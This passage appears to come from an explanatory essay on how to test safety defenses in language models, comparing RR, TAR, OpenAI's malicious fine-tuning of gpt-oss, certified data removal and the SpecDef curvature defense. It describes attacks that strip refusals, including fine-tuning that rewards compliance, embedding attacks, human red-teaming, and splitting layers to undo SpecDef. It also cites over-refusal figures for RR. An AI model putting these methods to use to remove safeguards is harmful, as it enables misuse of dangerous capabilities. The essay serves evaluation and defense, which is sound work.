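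The argument for the access rule is that a safeguard matters only for its effect on what people can do with the model. Someone using a hosted model through a website can only send prompts and read the replies. If the only successful attacks require the weights, that person can't carry them out.

Severe tests can also be useless for choosing between models. The strengthened embedding attack succeeded on every request against every model that Schwinn and Geisler tried, so a company that insisted on passing it could deploy none of them. A company that ranked defenses by fine-tuning results alone might deploy TAR on its website instead of RR, which resists prompts far better.

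The main objection is that access can change after the test. Someone can steal a hosted model's weights, or its provider can start selling fine-tuning. With open weights, the change is permanent. O'Brien and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's point that nobody can withdraw every copy of a model's weights once people can download them. The evaluator of an open-weight model therefore has to allow for attacks invented after its release.

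An attacker's success also depends on skill and patience. The human red-teamers who broke RR had less access than several of the automated attacks that mostly failed against it. A tester with the same access as a real attacker but less skill or patience will probably judge the defense too favorably.

Developers of open-weight models have often not followed even this rule. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had disclosed about their safety tests. Meta said it had evaluated chemical and biological risks but gave no methods or results, Alibaba published a short table of compliance rates, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations. The review found no sign that any of these companies had tested a model after removing its safeguards, although anyone who downloads the weights can remove them.

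### Testing beyond the attacker's access

Che and colleagues take the severity rule from engineering. Engineers design a building to hold several times the load they expect because they can't foresee every load. Similarly, a prompt test finds only the worst behavior the tester happened to elicit, so a harsher test leaves a margin for prompts nobody has tried. Their benchmark supports this, since light fine-tuning nearly always elicited harmful behavior at least as well as the best prompt attack.

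But the analogy is imperfect. A beam that holds three tons will hold one because loads differ only in size, whereas attacks also differ in kind. TAR withstood many fine-tuning runs that undid other defenses, yet its refusal version did badly against jailbreak prompts. Passing the harshest test therefore doesn't guarantee passing a milder one, and an evaluator who follows the severity rule still has to run both.

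The severity rule also needs a limit on attack strength, since every model fails if the tester keeps training it for long enough. Engineers can set safety margins from long records of real loads, but nobody has comparable records of attacks on language models. Che and colleagues say it is not yet clear how to turn the results of such evaluations into recommendations. A defense that fails only under an attack costing far more than any likely attacker would spend may still be worth having, but it gets no credit under the severity rule alone.

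### Matching the claim

Yoon and colleagues recommend that readers of an unlearning paper first identify the guarantee it claims and the baseline for that guarantee. The same advice works for other defenses. If a developer claims only that a model gives fewer harmful answers to people who type requests, prompt tests are the right evidence and fine-tuning results are irrelevant to that claim. If the developer claims to have removed the knowledge, fine-tuning results matter even for a hosted model, because the claim is about what the model contains.

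Yoon and colleagues agree that when the aim is to control what users see, it is often enough for a model not to answer. They argue that this is not enough when an application requires removing the data's influence, or requires the forgetting to survive later processing of the model.

The weakness of the wording rule is that the developer chooses the words. A developer could truthfully claim that an open-weight model refuses harmful requests sent in a single message, yet leave out the main danger, that someone will fine-tune it. One paper may also make both a broad claim and a narrow one, as the circuit-breaker paper does. An evaluator should generally test the most ambitious claim that readers are likely to rely on.

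The access rule helps a company decide whether to deploy a model, while the wording rule helps a reader decide whether to believe a paper. So it is consistent to reject a paper's claim that a defense removed a harmful behavior and still deploy that defense.

### A hosted model with RR and an open-weight model with TAR

The table shows which tests would decide under each rule.

| Rule | Hosted model with RR | Open-weight model with TAR |
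|---|---|---|
| Access | Prompts from skilled people and adaptive searches, including long conversations | Anything that a person with the weights can do, from prompts to well-tuned fine-tuning |
| Severity | Embedding attacks and fine-tuning | The same as under the access rule |
| Wording, if the claim is removal | Any valid intervention that brings the behavior back | Any valid intervention that brings the behavior back |
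| Wording, if the claim is narrower | Prompts, for a claim of fewer harmful answers to single messages | Fine-tuning within the stated limit, for a claim of resisting a few hundred steps |

For RR's refusal version, the claim of removal fails under every rule. Red-teamers with a chat window, the lowest level of access, got harmful answers to about half of the requests, so this conclusion doesn't depend on whether fine-tuning is a fair test. RR did sharply reduce harmful answers to plain requests and to most automated attacks, so the narrower claim holds up.

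RR's biology version is harder to judge. On current evidence, it passes under the access rule and fails under the severity rule. Under the wording rule, it fails if the developer says the knowledge was "removed" and passes if the developer says that automated prompt attacks recover little of it. A company could reasonably offer this model through a website, since users there can't fine-tune it. But the company should not say "removed", and it should guard the weights as carefully as if it had never applied RR.

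With TAR, the access and severity rules agree, because the public has the same access as the harshest tester. The claim that TAR removed the harmful behavior fails under both, and under the wording rule. The narrower claim that TAR resists fine-tuning for a few hundred steps holds for many attacks but not all. It also doesn't cover jailbreak prompts, which the access rule would include.

The rules therefore give the same answer about removal whenever an attack available to the public succeeds, and they nearly always do for models with open weights. They differ mainly on models whose weights are kept private. For these, the developer should use the test that matches users' access to decide whether to deploy the model, and the harsher test to decide how to describe the defense and how much to spend on protecting the weights.

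### How OpenAI chose its test

In August 2025, OpenAI published an unusually explicit example of a developer making this choice. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested gpt-oss, whose weights it planned to release. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a model of this quality from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods.

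First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained it on biology problems with a web browser, and on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text.

The released model scored zero on one biology test with written answers because it refused to answer. After the malicious fine-tuning, it beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent. Training on security challenges helped much less, partly because the original model had never refused them.

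In OpenAI's tests, the fine-tuned model did worse overall than o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, it matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

In this procedure, OpenAI assumed that attackers would get past the refusals and asked what the model could then do for them, which avoids the question of whether training removed the behavior. Judging a defense requires knowing whether fine-tuning recovered a capability or taught it, but the distinction matters much less when deciding on a release, since the attacker benefits either way.

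The answer depends heavily on the comparison, though. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking significant. They also say their attack may fall short of the worst case because they had limited specialist data and simple tools, and did not add back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their result is therefore still a lower bound on the danger, though a better one than a test of the released model would give.

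Few developers can afford such a test. Dombrowski and colleagues offer a cheaper one, which estimates a model's effective dangerous capabilities as

accuracy on WMDP × rate of compliance with dangerous requests.

The "safety gap" is how much this number rises after someone removes the safeguards. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of the WMDP questions correctly and complies with 10 percent of dangerous requests. Its score is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 90 percent and accuracy stays the same, the score becomes 0.63 and the gap is 0.56. The toolkit's harmful fine-tuning uses only 51 requests with answers, so a small developer could run it. In tests on models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size, as one would expect if larger models have more knowledge for refusals to block.

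The product of compliance and accuracy is a crude estimate, because a model may comply most readily with the questions it knows least about. The two factors are still useful separately, since a gap in compliance shows that the safeguard was suppressing behavior, while a gap in accuracy shows that knowledge has returned.

The toolkit can also fine-tune a model on harmless data, to see whether an ordinary customer would accidentally destroy the safeguards. A defense that fails against a determined attacker may still be useful against accidents. Hossain and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to assess tamper resistance, so developers still choose which attacks to test against.

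### What a run of passes can establish

Whichever test is chosen, passing it is weaker evidence than failing it. As with the search for jailbreak prompts, one valid failure refutes a claim that the behavior was removed, while a pass shows only that the intervention the tester tried didn't elicit it.

Statistics can turn a run of passes into a number, but only for attempts of the same kind. Suppose a tester draws 100 prompts at random from some source and none of them elicits the behavior. Let p be the probability that a prompt from that source succeeds. If the tries are independent, the probability of no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 percent:

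p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

So the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 percent of such prompts succeed. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 tries with no success.

Even this bound is only limited reassurance, because if p were 2.95 percent, the next 100 random tries would produce at least one success 95 percent of the time. The bound also applies only to prompts drawn at random, and an attacker does not choose prompts that way. If 100 prompts in a collection of a million always work, a tester who tries 100 at random will miss all the working ones about 99 percent of the time, but an attacker who knows how to find one will succeed every time.

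The same problem affects fine-tuning, where a tester might repeat one attack with many random seeds. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show how misleading that could be in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They fine-tuned several versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until each scored more than 60 percent on WMDP's biosecurity questions. The table gives the average number of steps this took at three learning rates.

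| Version | Accuracy at the start | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 |
| RR | 25.1% | 300, but not in every run | 33 | 23 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not within 510 | 126 | 66 |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR scored only 30.7 percent after 510 steps. Running that attack a hundred times would have produced an impressive bound, but a learning rate five times higher defeated the defense in about 126 steps.

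The fair measure of a defense is how many more steps the attacker needs than with the undefended model. In this test, even the undefended model started below the 60 percent target, so fine-tuning taught the models something new as well as recovering what they had. At the highest rate in the table, TAR added about 46 steps. RR added about three, which is within the variation between runs.

### Certified removal

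A claim about every possible intervention needs a proof, and for simple models one exists. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, define removal by comparing two procedures. Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data and x the example to delete. One procedure trains on D and then applies a removal mechanism M. The other trains from scratch on D without x. The mechanism achieves ε-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

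e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε.

The condition must hold for every dataset and every example. If ε is 0.1, the ratio stays between about 0.90 and 1.11. Someone who initially thought the two histories equally likely could become at most about 52.5 percent sure that the model had ever trained on x, whatever tests they ran. No attack suite can give this guarantee, because the guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

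Guo and colleagues achieve certified removal for linear classifiers, such as logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. Such a model has exactly one best set of weights. Deleting an example shifts those weights slightly, and one correction based on the slope and curvature of the loss brings the model very close to the weights that retraining would produce. The small remaining error could still reveal the deleted example, so the developer hides the error by adding a random term to the loss during the original training.

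Being close to the retrained model is not enough. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which each training example affects one weight, and that weight is exactly zero without the example. A removal procedure that leaves the weight at a tiny nonzero value produces almost the same model as retraining, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the example was in the data.

None of this carries over to RR or TAR. The proof does not apply because a language model's loss has no unique best solution. The correction requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the model has weights. The number of operations grows with the cube of the number of weights, reaching about 5 × 10²⁹ for 8 billion weights. The random term has to be present during the original training, but these defenses start from a finished model. The error bound also grows with the number of deleted examples, and knowledge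 of a subject may come from thousands of documents. The developer also has to identify the documents to delete, which nobody can do for a general readiness to comply with harmful requests.

Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one example can affect the model, would make it unnecessary to remove a single record. Guo and colleagues note that it usually lowers accuracy a lot. It is also designed to protect single records, not to keep a model from learning a subject that many documents cover.

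Certified removal has another limitation, which even unlimited computing power would not fix. Its definition concerns how likely two procedures are to produce a given model, but an evaluator usually receives only one finished set of weights. One developer might never use the forbidden documents, while another trains on them, applies a removal procedure and ends up with identical weights. No test of the weights could then show which developer had used the documents. To certify deletion, an auditor therefore needs to know what data and procedure the developer used.

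That history may be what matters for a privacy law, but it matters much less for harmful capabilities, because two identical models are equally dangerous however they were trained. Proof that a developer deleted certain documents would not show that the model lacks the knowledge in them, since the documents the developer kept may contain the same facts.

### Comparing with a retrained model

Yoon and colleagues propose a more practical version of the same comparison. They want researchers who claim unlearning to report how closely the model matches one trained without the forbidden data. They accept that retraining a frontier model is often infeasible, and suggest substitutes. If the data entered during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage without it. Otherwise, a smaller retraining study or the last version saved before the data was introduced might serve. They say researchers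 with no reasonable substitute should make a weaker claim, such as non-disclosure.

This could work for the biology versions of RR and TAR, at least at small scale. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data already serve as references of this kind, and their fine-tuning test with Wikipedia articles is the sort of check Yoon and colleagues recommend. The refusal versions have no obvious reference.

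Comparing a defended model with a retrained reference model helps avoid rewarding blanket refusal. The retrained model may still answer some questions correctly from other sources, and it may make things up when it lacks the facts. A defended model that refuses every question on the subject therefore differs clearly from the reference, even though it looks perfect on a test of wrong answers.

In practice, the comparison isn't a certificate either. The mathematical definition covers all possible models, but researchers can compare only a sample of behavior from a few of them. If two models give similar answers to 1,000 questions, that limits how much they differ on questions of that kind, but it doesn't show that they will respond in the same way to fine-tuning. The earlier proof in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* showed that two models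 whose internal states reveal equally little can relearn at very different speeds.

### Limits on slowing an attacker

If no one can certify that the knowledge is gone, a developer might still hope to guarantee that recovering it will be expensive. Rosati and colleagues examine how far that is possible. They treat tamper resistance as an attempt to increase the number of steps that fine-tuning needs. In the standard theory, for a well-behaved loss and the best method that uses only gradients, the number of steps that guarantees success is roughly

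√(2L) · r / √s,

where r is the distance from the starting weights to good ones, s is how far from the best loss the attacker is willing to stop, and L measures how sharply the loss can curve. The defender has little control over r, because a pretrained model already starts close to weights that work well for most tasks. That leaves L. Raising it a hundredfold makes the guaranteed number of steps ten times as large, and it forces the attacker to use smaller learning rates.

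SpecDef, the defense that Rosati and colleagues built on this idea, scales up some weight matrices by a factor α in certain directions and inserts a layer after each one to cancel the change. The model still computes the same function, but the loss is far more sharply curved. With α at 10,000, training an unlearned Llama model ruined it within about 13 steps at every learning rate they tried. Defenses that had looked tamper-resistant, including TAR, had failed in the same kind of test.

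SpecDef is a counterexample to the severity rule. A tester who tried standard fine-tuning at every reasonable learning rate would conclude that it was the strongest defense available. But it removes nothing, because by design it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Rosati and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about SpecDef could simply combine each enlarged layer with the one that cancels it.

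They also prove that hiding the trick better would not be enough. Suppose the defense raises the largest singular value of any weight matrix, which is the most that matrix can stretch a vector, to M. An attacker can split each layer into k layers and spread the stretching among them, so that no matrix stretches by more than M^(1/k). If M is a million, splitting each layer into three lowers the maximum to 100. The model's size and the resources the attacker needs grow only about in proportion to k, while the stretching factor shrinks much faster.

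In a test with a single defended layer and α set to 1 million, the model passed the 60 percent mark after about 100 steps with two added layers and after 30 steps with three. On a small model with every layer defended and α set to 10 million, undoing the defense raised memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The extra memory and time would inconvenience a hobbyist but would not stop a well-funded group.

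Rosati and colleagues conclude that defenses that slow down optimization cannot provide security against a capable attacker. Their proof assumes, among other things, a limit on how strongly the network's nonlinear parts can amplify their input. It also concerns defenses that change the loss curvature while leaving the model's outputs nearly unchanged. TAR changes the outputs substantially, so it is debatable whether the theorem covers it, although TAR still failed in the experiments.

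The theorem does not rule out every kind of tamper resistance. The paper suggests looking at methods that don't depend on the speed of training, such as hardware that checks which model it is running or encryption that permits only certain computations. It still describes defenses like SpecDef as useful where there is no adversary, for example to keep ordinary users from accidentally removing a safeguard, but SpecDef currently blocks harmless training too.

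Newer work on the original training stage also measures resistance by how much fine-tuning an attacker needs to undo it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered data and, at intervals during that training, pushed them to do worse on medical knowledge, which stood in for hazardous knowledge. With a 1-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to reach the performance of an unfiltered model as they did when the model was trained with filtering alone. This is a large gain, but it is only a ratio for one kind of fine-tuning on a small model, and it doesn't show that the knowledge is out of reach.

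### Wording an evaluator can defend

An evaluator who cannot certify removal can still report precisely what was tested and what the results were. The report should identify the exact weights and the testers' access. It should describe their budget in enough detail for another team to reproduce it, including the number of attempts, the training steps, the amount and type of data, and the range of settings searched. It should name the attacks and state whether people who knew how the defense worked designed any of them. For each result, it should give the score of an undefended model under the same attack and, where one exists, of a model that never had the knowledge. It should also report how much general ability the model kept, measured with written answers as well as multiple choice. It should include the date, because later attacks may be stronger.

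For the hosted model with RR, a defensible statement would be:

In tests from 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct with representation rerouting (RR) gave harmful answers to at most 7.5 percent of 240 requests under any one of six automated text attacks. Skilled people using only a chat window got harmful answers to 51.7 percent, with up to 30 minutes per person for each request. In 2025, an adaptive attack with a large computing budget succeeded on every request against a circuit-breaker model. RR also raised refusals of ordinary harmless requests from 2.2 to 6.2 percent. RR reduces casual misuse through text, but these tests do not support a claim that it removed the harmful behavior.

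For the biosecurity version of TAR, it would be:

In tests by TAR's developers, the defended model's accuracy on biosecurity questions averaged 35.2 percent across 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each, compared with 70.5 percent for the undefended model. Outside testers raised a released version's accuracy above 60 percent with 1,000 steps. Before any attack, TAR's second release solved 4.8 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original model. TAR delays some fine-tuning attacks, but it greatly reduces general ability and does poorly against attackers who use more steps or better-tuned settings.
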